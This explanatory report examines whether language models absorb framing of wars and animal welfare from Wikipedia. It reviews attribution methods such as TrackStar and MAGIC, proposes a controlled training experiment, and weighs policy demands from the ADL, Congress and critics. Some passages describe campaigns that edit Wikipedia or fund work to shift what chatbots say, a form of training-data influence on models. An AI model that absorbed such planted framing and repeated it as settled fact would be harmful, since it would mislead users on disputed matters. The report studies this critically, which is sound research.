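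The researchers wrote 80 questions and search phrases about animal welfare, such as "Supermarket E cage free eggs". They wrote another 90 about the same companies and people but on unrelated topics, such as how many stores a supermarket has. If the edits affect only what a model learns about animal welfare, they should matter only for the first 80.

### TrackStar

A text's gradient is the list of adjustments to a model's internal numbers that would make the text more probable. TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, treats two texts with similar gradients as teaching the model similar things. It works in four steps:

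1. Compute the gradient of the question and of every candidate passage.
2. Scale down the numbers that are usually large, so that a few of them don't dominate.
3. Compress each gradient to about 65,000 numbers and scale them all to the same length.
4. Multiply the question's numbers by the passage's, one by one, and add up the results.

The score ranges from −1 to 1. In a model with only two internal numbers, the question's gradient might be (4, 3) and a passage's (3, 4), both of length 5. The score would be (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. A passage with the gradient (−4, 3) would score −0.28, so training on it would tend to make the question's text less probable.

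Brazilek and colleagues applied TrackStar to Llama 3.1 8B and 36 pairs of passages. Each pair contained two sections of the same article, one on animal welfare and one on something else. By chance, half of the highest-scoring passages would be about animal welfare. These passages made up 68% of the top five for the animal-welfare questions and 52%, which is indistinguishable from chance, for the other questions.

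Taking both passages from the same article rules out the article's popularity as an explanation. But TrackStar scored only the 72 passages the researchers gave it. It did not search Llama's training data, which Meta has not published, and a passage written after Llama was trained could score just as highly. The result shows that, as expected, the model associates text about animal welfare with questions about the subject.

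Chang and colleagues' tests suggest another difficulty, which is that the passages that most influence an answer may not state the fact in question. They searched all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training text for passages relevant to thousands of facts. They then trained the model for one more step on each passage and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. TrackStar's passages raised the probability by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for passages from an ordinary keyword search. Yet keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. When the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top result was a biography of a professor called Alemayehu Mariam.

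The passages that do most to make a model call an event a massacre may therefore describe other massacres. In that case, even a perfect attribution method wouldn't trace the answer to the Wikipedia article on that event.

### MAGIC

TrackStar measures similarity, while MAGIC estimates what would have happened without a document. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) describe the method in *MAGIC*:

1. Train a model and save its state along the way.
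2. Measure the model's penalty on a test text, meaning how badly it predicts the words.
3. Work backwards through training to find how the penalty would have changed if each document had counted slightly more or less.
4. Use these rates of change to predict the effect of removing documents altogether:

predicted penalty = actual penalty − sum of the removed documents' rates

If a document's rate is −0.003, removing it should raise the penalty by 0.003, so the document had helped the model.

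When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the examples used to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter model, MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the results of retraining it. The predictions get worse as more data is removed, and making them for each test text costs three to five times as much as training the model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training their 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at about $2.75 million, so tracing one answer through all of its training could cost $8 million to $14 million. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) looks for a way to handle many test texts at once.

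Brazilek and colleagues avoided this computation by tracing only a brief fine-tuning stage. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 236 passages, half from the advocates' edits and half from random Wikipedia articles. They ran the fine-tuning with the passages in five different orders. Each time, the ten most influential passages for the animal-welfare questions all came from the advocates' edits. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten came from those edits, about as many as expected by chance.

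### Perplexity

In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the advocates' passages and another on the random ones. They compared the copies by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average penalty per token)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower is better.

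| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on random Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the advocates' passages | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The reported 32% fall is the difference between 12.4 and 8.4. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the fall is 29%. The abstract describes the test text as "held-out", meaning the model was not trained on it, but the methods section mentions only the two sets of passages used for fine-tuning. If the researchers tested each copy on the passages it was fine-tuned on, some of the improvement comes from memorization.

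### What the animal-welfare study leaves open

The comparison passages included no animal-welfare text by other writers. An egg producer's press release about its cages might have scored just as well as the advocates' account of the same cages, so the study can't separate the effect of topic from that of framing. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest topic-matched text as a next step. For articles about wars, the main question is whether a model that learns about Gaza from an article also learns to call the war a genocide.

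The edits also added information. The most consistently influential ones gave concrete, dated details, such as a restaurant group's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens and a campaign group's complaint that progress was slow. Brief statements of a politician's position rarely ranked near the top. Renaming an article adds no facts, so its effect could be much weaker.

The researchers also point out that influencing the text a model predicts is different from influencing a chatbot's answers. Their published examples are questions and search phrases without answers, so MAGIC seems to have measured how well the model predicted the wording of the questions, which is only weak evidence of how it would reply.

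The researchers nevertheless argue that the 125 edits have already influenced commercial models. They estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in those models than in their experiment, because developers repeat Wikipedia in training and because news reports and campaign material contain the same information. But the experiment is a poor basis for this estimate, because half of the passages used in fine-tuning came from the advocates. If those 118 passages average 300 tokens, and a developer repeats them nine times in a run of 15 trillion tokens, they make up about one token in 47 million. Olmo 3's recipe also shows that not every developer repeats Wikipedia. And if newspapers report the same broken promises, a model could learn about them without the edits.

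Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and all three authors disclose ties to animal-welfare research organisations. They recommend Wikipedia editing to campaigners as a cheap way to influence AI, so they had a reason to hope for a large effect. That doesn't make their numbers wrong, but independent researchers should repeat the work with stricter controls.

### Searching the training text

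If a developer publishes its training data, anyone can search it for the wording of an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* to do this for the OLMo 2 models, whose training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The program finds word sequences in an answer that also appear word for word in the data. It keeps the longest and most unusual, roughly one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. The search takes about four and a half seconds.

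A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. Many newspapers may contain the same sentence, or the model may have produced an ordinary phrase without copying it. A match is much better evidence that the wording came from Wikipedia if the phrase is unusual and appears in a Wikipedia article and its copies but not in the reports the article cites. Researchers could collect such phrases from articles on wars before looking at any model's answers.

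OLMoTrace isn't well suited to finding framings, because many of them are short. "Nuseirat massacre" is only two words, and the program might discard it for a longer sequence. If a phrase occurs more than ten times in the data, the program retrieves ten of those occurrences at random, which can't show whether Wikipedia or the press used the phrase more.

Counting each rival name for a disputed event and sorting the results by website would work better. If 950 of 1,000 uses of a name came from newspapers, Wikipedia would be an unlikely main source. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts exact phrases in two open collections with infini-gram, the search index that OLMoTrace also uses. The collection has to match what the model learned from, and the paper cautions that one of its two only approximates what OLMo 2 learned from. It also counts phrases in post-training data that pairs a preferred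 answer with a rejected one. A phrase found there may come from the rejected answer, so its presence doesn't show that training rewarded it.

Finding no match proves even less, since a model can reproduce a framing in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which the researchers had renamed variables and functions. On longer snippets, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first far less often than a competing tool did, because every new name interrupted the match. Synthetic questions and answers based on a Wikipedia passage would cause the same problem.

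### A proposed test with rival versions

Nobody seems to have trained a model on rival versions of articles about a war. The following design is a proposal, and its quantities are only examples.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide a template in *Hubble*. They trained pairs of models on the same text, but added extra passages to the training data of one model in each pair. These included Wikipedia passages on recent events, and each passage appeared between 0 and 256 times. For some sentences, they chose at random between two wordings with the same meaning, which comes close to a test of framing. Models memorised a passage better if it made up a larger share of the training text, and could forget it if it appeared only early in training. However, the study was about memorisation and did not test how models describe disputed events.

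For wars, the test could run as follows:

1. Researchers choose 600 articles on battles, attacks and disputed places, half of them obscure. Writers produce two versions of each, A and B, with the same facts and length but different names, order, emphasis and attribution. Both versions include a few harmless invented details.
2. The researchers remove existing copies of these articles from the rest of the training data, including copies on other websites, but leave the news reports in.
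3. They train two 7-billion-parameter models. One gets version A of a random half of the articles and version B of the rest, and the other gets the reverse. All other text, and its order, is identical.
4. They assign each article at random to appear once, six times or 30 times. Six is close to the number of passes over English Wikipedia in Soofi S's training, and 30 allows for copies on other sites and synthetic text.
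5. They give both models the same post-training and question them before and after it, with web search off.

Swapping the versions makes each article its own control. If the news reports in the training data favor one side, they affect both models equally.

The questions would avoid both names, for example "What happened in the Nuseirat refugee camp in June 2024?" Ten questions per article with 20 answers to each would give 120,000 answers per model at each stage. A program could count names and attributions, and people who didn't know which model had written an answer could check a sample. The main measure would be:

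effect = share of answers with A's wording from the model trained on A − the same share from the model trained on B

If the shares are 46% and 40%, the effect is 6 percentage points. Each level of repetition covers 200 articles. If the effect varies between articles with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error at each level is 1.96 × 20 ÷ √200, or about 2.8 points.

Equal length matters because the effect of more text can be mistaken for the effect of a stronger framing. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares training on documents about compassion for animals with training on short question-and-answer examples. The documents gave the model 5.12 million relevant tokens and the examples only 0.19 million, so quantity could explain part of any difference in the results.

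Questioning the models both before and after post-training matters because post-training can reverse an effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained models with extra text about AI systems that behave well or badly, then gave them all the same post-training. Extra text about good behaviour cut the rate of harmful choices from 34% to 9%. The model given extra text about bad behaviour also made harmful choices less often than the one given no extra text, so testing only the finished models would have given the wrong idea of what that text had taught them.

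This test is affordable, at about $45,000 before post-training and testing. Ettinger and colleagues released a 157-billion-token version of Olmo 3's training mix for experiments. At the training speed they report for their 7-billion-parameter model, one run on this mix would take about 5,700 chip-hours and cost about $11,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The total covers training both models twice, with the text in a different order the second time.

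The smaller mix makes inheritance easier to find, because an article that appears once makes up about 38 times as large a share of it as of the full 5.93 trillion tokens. A positive result would therefore need confirmation in full-length runs, which would cost roughly $430,000 each. A negative result would be stronger evidence, although much larger models might still learn framings that these models don't.

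The researchers should decide beforehand what would count against inheritance. A reasonable rule would require that, after post-training and with six repetitions, the effect's whole margin of error lies below 3 points while the models can still recall the invented details. This would mean the models had learned from the articles without passing on the framing. The third premise of the inheritance argument would fail if the effect was also absent before post-training, and the fourth would fail if the effect was clear before post-training and then disappeared. If the models couldn't recall the invented details either, the articles had too little weight at that level of repetition, which would count against the second premise.

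### Before and after a title change

Wikipedia's editors create a natural experiment whenever they rename an article. Researchers could compare a model trained on a snapshot of Wikipedia from before "Israel-Hamas war" became "Gaza war" with one trained on a later snapshot, and count how often each uses the new name.

News organisations may change their usage at the same time, as they did with "Kyiv". To allow for this, the researchers could also study articles for which editors proposed a new name in the same period and rejected it:

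effect = rise in use of the new name after accepted proposals − rise in use of the proposed name after rejected ones

Suppose the share of answers using the new names rises 15 points, from 20% in the earlier model to 35% in the later one, while the share using the rejected names rises 11 points, from 20% to 31%. The 4-point difference might be due to Wikipedia.

A more serious problem is that a model with a recent snapshot may have learned mostly from old versions of the articles. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month whose versions gave each model the lowest perplexity. The RedPajama model fitted versions from mid-2019 best, although its training data included a snapshot from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from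 before 2023, many of them from web crawls. Models trained on the Pile, which repeats its March 2020 Wikipedia snapshot three times, fitted versions from that month best.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to newer models. Llama 3.1 8B matched Wikipedia as it stood in May 2019, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 matched September 2018, although both models' training data run to December 2023. Before comparing answers, researchers would therefore have to check that the later model predicts the renamed versions better than the old ones. They would also need more than 50 articles, because Cheng and colleagues' results became less consistent with that few. A hundred accepted and a hundred rejected proposals would be a sensible minimum.

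Existing open models offer few suitable pairs. *OLMo-Detect* and Ettinger and colleagues trace the Wikipedia text in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 to the same collection, Dolma, so the two generations probably share a snapshot. Ideally, a developer would remove web copies of the renamed articles and then run one recipe twice, changing only the snapshot. Later snapshots also contain some text written with the help of language models. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* that this influence is about 1% in some categories, which is probably too little to matter here.

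An effect close to zero would count against inheritance if the later model had clearly learned the renamed versions; otherwise the comparison would be inconclusive. A positive result would be weaker evidence of inheritance than one from the rival versions, because editors are more likely to accept a new name when people outside Wikipedia are already starting to use it.

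## Proposals for handling contested framing

Campaigners and politicians have demanded remedies without waiting for tests of whether language models learn framing from Wikipedia. Some of their proposals depend on this being true. For example, removing Wikipedia's articles from the training data would not change how models frame wars if the models don't learn framing from them. Other proposals could be worthwhile either way, because people read the articles and chatbots look them up.

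### Giving Wikipedia less weight

In *Editing for Hate*, the ADL asked AI companies to "deprioritize" Wikipedia on Jews, Israel and the Middle East conflict until Wikipedia deals with its bias. It proposed that chatbots cite original sources such as Reuters instead, or warn users that Wikipedia can be biased, and that developers reconsider whether to train on Wikipedia at all. The ADL also wants technology companies to leave out Wikipedia articles on contentious topics, and any article tagged as having disputed neutrality, unless they can verify the content.

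The request about training has the least evidence behind it, although it needs the most. It depends on models picking up the framing of these articles and keeping it through post-training, which nobody has tested for wars. It would also be hard to carry out, because copies on other websites and synthetic questions based on the articles would remain in the data. The request about citations depends only on an article being slanted and the chatbot repeating the slant. A company could act on it right away by changing how its search ranks pages.

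Both requests also depend on the assumption that whatever replaces Wikipedia would be better. Tech for Palestine objects that AI companies would be replacing an encyclopedia based on scholarship with American news articles, which it considers biased towards Israel. The ADL can reply that it is asking for the original sources that Wikipedia cites. But the sources cited in Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article include UN bodies, human rights groups and academic journals, so a chatbot that followed the footnotes would often reach the same conclusion as the article. Its answers would be much closer to the ADL's view only if it also ranked news agencies above those sources, and that ranking would have to be justified separately.

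Excluding articles with a neutrality tag would reward the conduct that the ADL complains about, because anyone could keep an article away from chatbots by keeping the dispute going. A company could reduce this risk by counting only tags that an uninvolved administrator had approved. Dropping Wikipedia might also leave a chatbot with little except partisan websites when it answers questions about obscure villages and militias, the subjects on which chatbots have cited the Pravda network.

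### Labels and audits

In a 2026 paper for the INSS, Lir makes a milder proposal that applies where research has shown systematic and persistent bias. She wants governments to consider asking companies to label sensitive material from Wikipedia and present it beside academic, official and other encyclopedic sources. This assumes that readers can allow for a framing once they know its source. Labelling could work for pages that a chatbot retrieves, but not for wording learned in training, because the system has no record of which document the wording came from. In a war, the official sources are also usually the warring parties themselves.

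Labeling a disputed term where it appears, as in "genocide, a finding that Israel rejects", shows readers which word is contested, which a general warning about Wikipedia does not. Applied consistently, this practice would also put a label on "invasion", because Russia rejects that word. The label is therefore useful only if it identifies who uses the term and who rejects it. Labels would not address framing through order and emphasis, because there is no single term to mark.

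The case for auditing models in every language they serve is stronger, because their answers vary by language. A developer can check whether the answers are consistent, for instance whether the Hebrew and Arabic answers give the same death toll and attribute it to the same source. This avoids the usual objection that nobody agrees on the right answers. Chupilkin's audit of 112 languages required 22,400 scores per model, which a program can collect cheaply. Hiring native speakers to check the translations would cost more.

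Consistency across languages doesn't guarantee fairness, because a developer could achieve it by spreading the English framing to every language. The ADL suggests something with the same weakness for Wikipedia, which is to choose "gold standard" versions of controversial pages and translate them for the other editions. If the English versions were chosen, the other editions would receive the articles on Zionism and Hamas that the ADL itself considers badly biased.

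### Reviewing banned editors' work

When the Arbitration Committee sanctioned editors in January 2025, the ADL called on Wikipedia to start undoing the harm those editors had caused. By October 2026, according to Israel National News, the ADL's Jonathan Greenblatt had asked the Wikimedia Foundation to audit the banned editors' work. The later demand was more careful because an audit could find that most of the work was sound, while the earlier demand assumed it was harmful.

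Lir proposes reviewing banned editors' edits in stages, limited to the subjects and periods covered by each ban. Software may flag an edit, but people decide whether it is biased. The proposal assumes that editors who behaved badly also tended to write bad text. The Committee judged only conduct, and a rude editor may still summarise a source correctly, so there is good reason to check the edits rather than delete them all.

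Checking banned editors' work would be manageable one editor at a time. Lir describes an editor whom Wikipedia permanently banned in February 2026 after more than 25,900 edits to articles. At five minutes per edit, checking every edit would take about 2,160 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, while checking a random sample of 400 would take about 33 hours. If 80 of those needed correcting, the estimated rate for all the edits would be 20%, give or take four percentage points. Reviewers could also check 400 edits by unbanned editors on the same pages, without knowing who had made which edits. If the two rates were similar, there would be little reason to single out the banned editors.

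### Changing how editors settle disputes over content

Bans don't help if biased editors are polite. Shira Klein made this complaint about an earlier arbitration case, on the history of the Holocaust in Poland. In Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia’s Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth*, she says the arbitrators punished incivility but did nothing about misrepresented or fringe sources. She said their message was that falsifying the past is fine, "just be nice about it".

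The ADL proposes that the Wikimedia Foundation vet experts on the conflict, who would publish official evaluations of contentious pages. Editors would then discuss the evaluations and vote on whether to adopt them. Only specially appointed editors could close a formal discussion, and they would decide it on the merits. The ADL cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when a small group of editors with medical expertise screened changes to the most contentious pages.

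Tech for Palestine argues that expert boards and task forces sound innocuous but would give pro-Israel organisations a route to editorial control. The ADL's plan leaves the final decision with editors, which weakens that objection. The choice of experts would still matter a great deal, because historians of Zionism disagree about the subject itself, whereas doctors mostly agree on what counts as evidence about a vaccine. A panel chosen only for its members' publications on genocide might well endorse the wording that the ADL dislikes.

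Editors already make such choices, and not always by a clear rule. RealClearInvestigations, an American news site, examined a list of "best sources" on Zionism that editors had compiled. The editors left out a book by Gil Troy partly because he is a historian of the American presidency, but included one by Shahid Alam, an emeritus professor of economics. There may be a good explanation, such as the content of the two books, but any panel of experts would still need to publish its criteria and apply them to both sides.

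A narrower reform would have a panel decide only whether a cited source supports the sentence it is attached to. This would meet Klein's objection without asking anyone to rule on Zionism. The Committee moved in this direction in 2025, when it treated misrepresenting sources as misconduct. Lir's proposal, also fairly modest, would require editors of sensitive topics to disclose any connection to an organisation, funded project or training programme. The rule would apply equally to pro-Israel editing courses and Tech for Palestine, and editors could disclose an affiliation without giving their names.

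Some editors think the existing rules are adequate. Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia for 25 years, argued in Techdirt in July 2026 that the rules support balanced articles on controversial subjects, but that the work takes research, patience and cooperation. She concedes that less prominent articles often don't get that attention. She is more convincing on why the rules can succeed than on what to do where too few people apply them.

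### The Foundation's own work on neutrality

The Foundation's main response has been its working group on common neutrality standards. The Foundation promised a group of active editors, trustees, researchers and advisers, in an announcement quoted in *Anti-Israel, Pro-Hamas Bias at Wikipedia Continues Despite Widespread Criticism* (2025), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection.

Common standards would help where weak policies cause slanted articles, but the Arabic edition, whose policy closely resembles the English one, is evidence that weak policies often aren't the cause. Enforcement also requires uninvolved editors, and a small edition may not have enough of them. Lir considers the Foundation's review insufficiently independent and wants outside experts to conduct one, followed by an action plan with deadlines and regular progress reports. The Foundation could fund such a study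 without changing any article, but imposing a committee's findings on editors would end its long-standing policy of leaving content to them.

### Letters from the US Congress

On 30 April 2025, 23 members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote to the Foundation (Office of Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, 2025). They asked whether it had investigated links between prolific editors and Iran or Hamas, when it verified editors' identities, and whether it could provide data on disputes over antisemitic or anti-Israel bias. They relied mainly on the ADL's *Editing for Hate*. They suggested that some editors might be acting for foreign states, but the ADL's counts of edits could not show this.

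The Foundation's general counsel, Stephen LaPorte, replied on 15 May. Around the same time, Ed Martin, then the US attorney in Washington, raised the possibility of revoking the Foundation's tax-exempt status over foreign manipulation of articles.

The House Oversight Committee (2025) went much further on 27 August, when its chairman, James Comer, and Nancy Mace, who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee, requested six kinds of records going back to January 2023. One was identifying information, "such as names, IP addresses, registration dates, user activity logs", for editors the Arbitration Committee had acted against. Comer and Mace cited the ADL's report and DFRLab's research on pro-Kremlin manipulation.

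Comer and Mace argue that every online platform has to deal with manipulation, and that Congress needs to know how Wikipedia detects it and holds people to account. Larry Sanger supports them in *On the cybersecurity subcommittee’s Wikipedia investigation*, where he welcomes an inquiry into whether foreign or American government money pays for biased editing.

Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025), replies that the First Amendment gives Congress no authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. He asks readers to imagine Democrats demanding Fox News' internal messages and the identities of its sources. He thinks the investigation is meant to make volunteers afraid to add well-sourced facts about settlements or civilian deaths.

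Masnick's claim is too broad if it rules out any inquiry into covert payments by foreign governments, which are separate from an article's opinions. But the request for identifying data covered anyone the Arbitration Committee had sanctioned since 2023, whether or not they had a suspected foreign connection or had edited articles about Israel. It included the pro-Israel editors the committee banned. Comer and Mace could have learned most of what they said they wanted to know by asking for anonymised findings about state-backed editing.

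The demand may do damage even if the Foundation never complies. Molly White, who spent six years on Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, wrote that such threats make volunteers' work much harder. She had long dealt with people who tried to expose and harass editors, and added, "I liked it better when they weren't in Congress." About six weeks after the September deadline, Mace's office told JNS that the Foundation was "engaging" with the congressional committee but had not satisfied the request for documents.

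Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, sent the Foundation his own letter in October 2025. The committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia* gives his reasons, including Wikipedia's list of reliable sources and the effect of its alleged bias on AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cruz Says Wikipedia Has ‘Left-Wing Bias’*, he requested records on editorial practices and a list of arbitration cases about bias since 2020. The Foundation confirmed receiving the letter. One of its lawyers, Jacob Rogers, said in Ars Technica's *Ted Cruz doesn’t seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says* that much of the letter rested on misunderstandings, which the Foundation was happy to clear up.

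The ADL concedes that direct regulation of Wikipedia may be neither practical nor constitutional. It recommends hearings and a task force, and asks policymakers to consider a private programme to verify editors' identities. Verification would make it harder for one person to run several accounts. It would also create a list of names that a hacker could steal or a government could demand, and the August letter makes the risk of a government demand hard to dismiss. A system that checked each person once and kept no record would be safer, though it wouldn't reveal who was paying an editor.

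Lir wants Israel's government to treat biased articles as a strategic threat and adopt a decades-long national plan with a coordinating body. She insists that the plan should be transparent and avoid propaganda. But Israel is a party to the dispute, and other governments could use the same reasoning. Russia already justifies its fines against the Wikimedia Foundation as protection against false accounts of the war in Ukraine.

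### The case against the demands

Tech for Palestine considers these proposals parts of one campaign. It argues that Wikipedia's articles reflect scholarly consensus, so "balancing" them under pressure would make them less accurate. It puts Israel's propaganda budget for 2026 at $729 million, up from $150 million in 2025, including a $46.5 million contract to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. It also says the ADL has disclosed working with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it interprets as direct manipulation of their models. But companies also consult advocacy groups about hate speech, so working with the ADL doesn't by itself prove manipulation.

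A separate objection to identifying editors is that it endangers volunteers, whether or not the articles are biased. Common Dreams' *GOP Investigation Pressures Wikipedia to Reveal Identities of Editors Accused of 'Bias'* connects the House inquiry with the Heritage Foundation's plan to "identify and target" editors. Some countries have sent editors to penal colonies, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the Internet* (2026), and the Wikimedia Foundation is expanding its human rights team to protect editors. Exposing names would also make things worse for the editors whom the ADL wants to protect from harassment on talk pages.

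Defenders also argue that the alternatives are less open. In response to an earlier report that alleged bias against Israel, The Signpost (2024) pointed out that Wikipedia logs its edits, discussions and administrators' decisions in public. Newspapers and AI companies publish nothing comparable. The ADL could count tandem edits only because Wikipedia makes the records available. Openness makes bias easier to find but doesn't remove it, and an ordinary reader won't go through thousands of talk-page comments.

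Tech for Palestine demands that Jimmy Wales leave the Foundation's board and disable his account. It cites his support for Israel, a $900,000 prize he received from an Israeli foundation, and his interventions over the "Gaza genocide" article and, in November 2026, "Zionism". A trustee who argues about an article has unusual influence, even when he says he is writing in a personal capacity. But the prize doesn't determine whether his objections are right.

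### Two questions under three rules

Greenblatt demands that AI companies stop presenting contested framing as settled fact, but his demand leaves open how a chatbot should tell which matters are settled. It could follow Wikipedia, follow courts and international bodies, or report the dispute. These rules lead to quite different answers to "Is Israel committing genocide in Gaza?" and "Which country does Crimea belong to?"

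| Rule | Genocide in Gaza | Crimea |
|---|---|---|
| Follow English Wikipedia | Yes | Ukraine |
| Follow courts alone | No ruling yet | No ruling on sovereignty |
| Follow international bodies as well | Yes, according to a UN commission; the ICJ has not ruled | Ukraine, according to the UN General Assembly |
| Report the dispute | Most genocide scholars who have published on the war say yes; Israel, several other governments and some scholars disagree | Ukraine in international law, according to most governments; Russia controls it and claims it |

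**Following the encyclopedia** works well for Crimea, where the sources that English Wikipedia accepts mostly agree. On Gaza, a chatbot's answer would depend on the date. Wikipedia presented genocide as an accusation in July 2024 and stated it without attribution in November 2025. In between, a version that RealClearInvestigations quoted in June 2025 said Israel was committing genocide "according to" a UN committee, Amnesty International and others. A chatbot following this rule would have gone from reporting an accusation to stating a fact in 16 months. Some change was reasonable as the evidence grew, but the user would see only the latest wording. The rule also leaves open which encyclopedia to follow, and a chatbot following Ruwiki would describe Crimea as part of Russia.

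**Following courts** does not yet settle whether Israel has committed genocide, although the approach seems more neutral. In January 2024 the ICJ ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocidal acts, without deciding whether any had occurred. Its final judgment is probably years away. The International Criminal Court's warrants of November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, were for war crimes and crimes against humanity, not genocide. The statement that no court has ruled is accurate, but many people would take it to mean that Israel has not committed genocide.

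The same rule makes Crimea's status look much more unsettled than it is. An arbitration tribunal declined in 2020 to decide who has sovereignty there. The European Court of Human Rights found in January 2021 that Russia had controlled the peninsula since 27 February 2014, but did not rule on whether the annexation was lawful. The clearest international answer comes from a political body, the UN General Assembly, which in March 2014 declared Crimea's referendum on joining Russia invalid and called on states not to recognise any change in the peninsula's status.

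Including international bodies fixes the answer on Crimea but creates a difficulty over Gaza. The UN commission of inquiry that found genocide in September 2025 is not a court, and its conclusion doesn't bind the International Court of Justice. A chatbot would have to explain the difference between the two bodies, and in doing so it would already be reporting the dispute.

**Reporting the dispute** can err in the other direction by creating false balance. "Ukraine and Russia both claim Crimea" is true, but it suggests that the two claims are roughly equal. An answer can mention a minority view without creating false balance if it accurately states how much support each position has and from whom.

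Chatbots should take care with even accurate numbers. The General Assembly's vote on Crimea was 100 in favour and 11 against, with 58 abstentions. The countries in favour made up 90% of those that voted for or against, but only 52% of the UN's 193 members. A chatbot could make the result sound overwhelming by giving only the first percentage, or narrow by giving only the second. A more informative answer would add that abstaining did not mean recognising Crimea as Russian, and that very few governments have done so.

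A party's denial shouldn't be enough to make a matter open, or any government could make a fact count as disputed by rejecting it. The answer can still report the denial and attribute it. The question about Gaza is different because some specialists and governments outside the conflict also reject the finding, and a case is before the court. Someone who thinks the scholarship has settled the question may object that this gives governments too much influence. They have a point, since a foreign ministry doesn't have the expertise of a research institute. To address this, the answer can name scholars and governments separately instead of counting them together.

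The last of the three rules handles both questions best, provided the chatbot separates what is agreed from what is disputed. Russia controls Crimea, but most governments reject its claim to sovereignty, so the chatbot can give a short answer: "Ukraine, though Russia occupies it." Few independent sources dispute that the war in Gaza killed tens of thousands of people and destroyed much of the territory. The legal disagreement is mainly about whether Israel intended to destroy Palestinians as a group. An answer that explains this and gives the dates of the main findings is much more informative than "yes", "no" or "it's complicated".

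Such an answer also has to change when the evidence changes. Once the ICJ rules on Gaza, a chatbot should lead with the judgment, as it now should for Myanmar and the Rohingya. Scholars who define genocide more broadly could still disagree with the outcome, and the answer would have to include their view.
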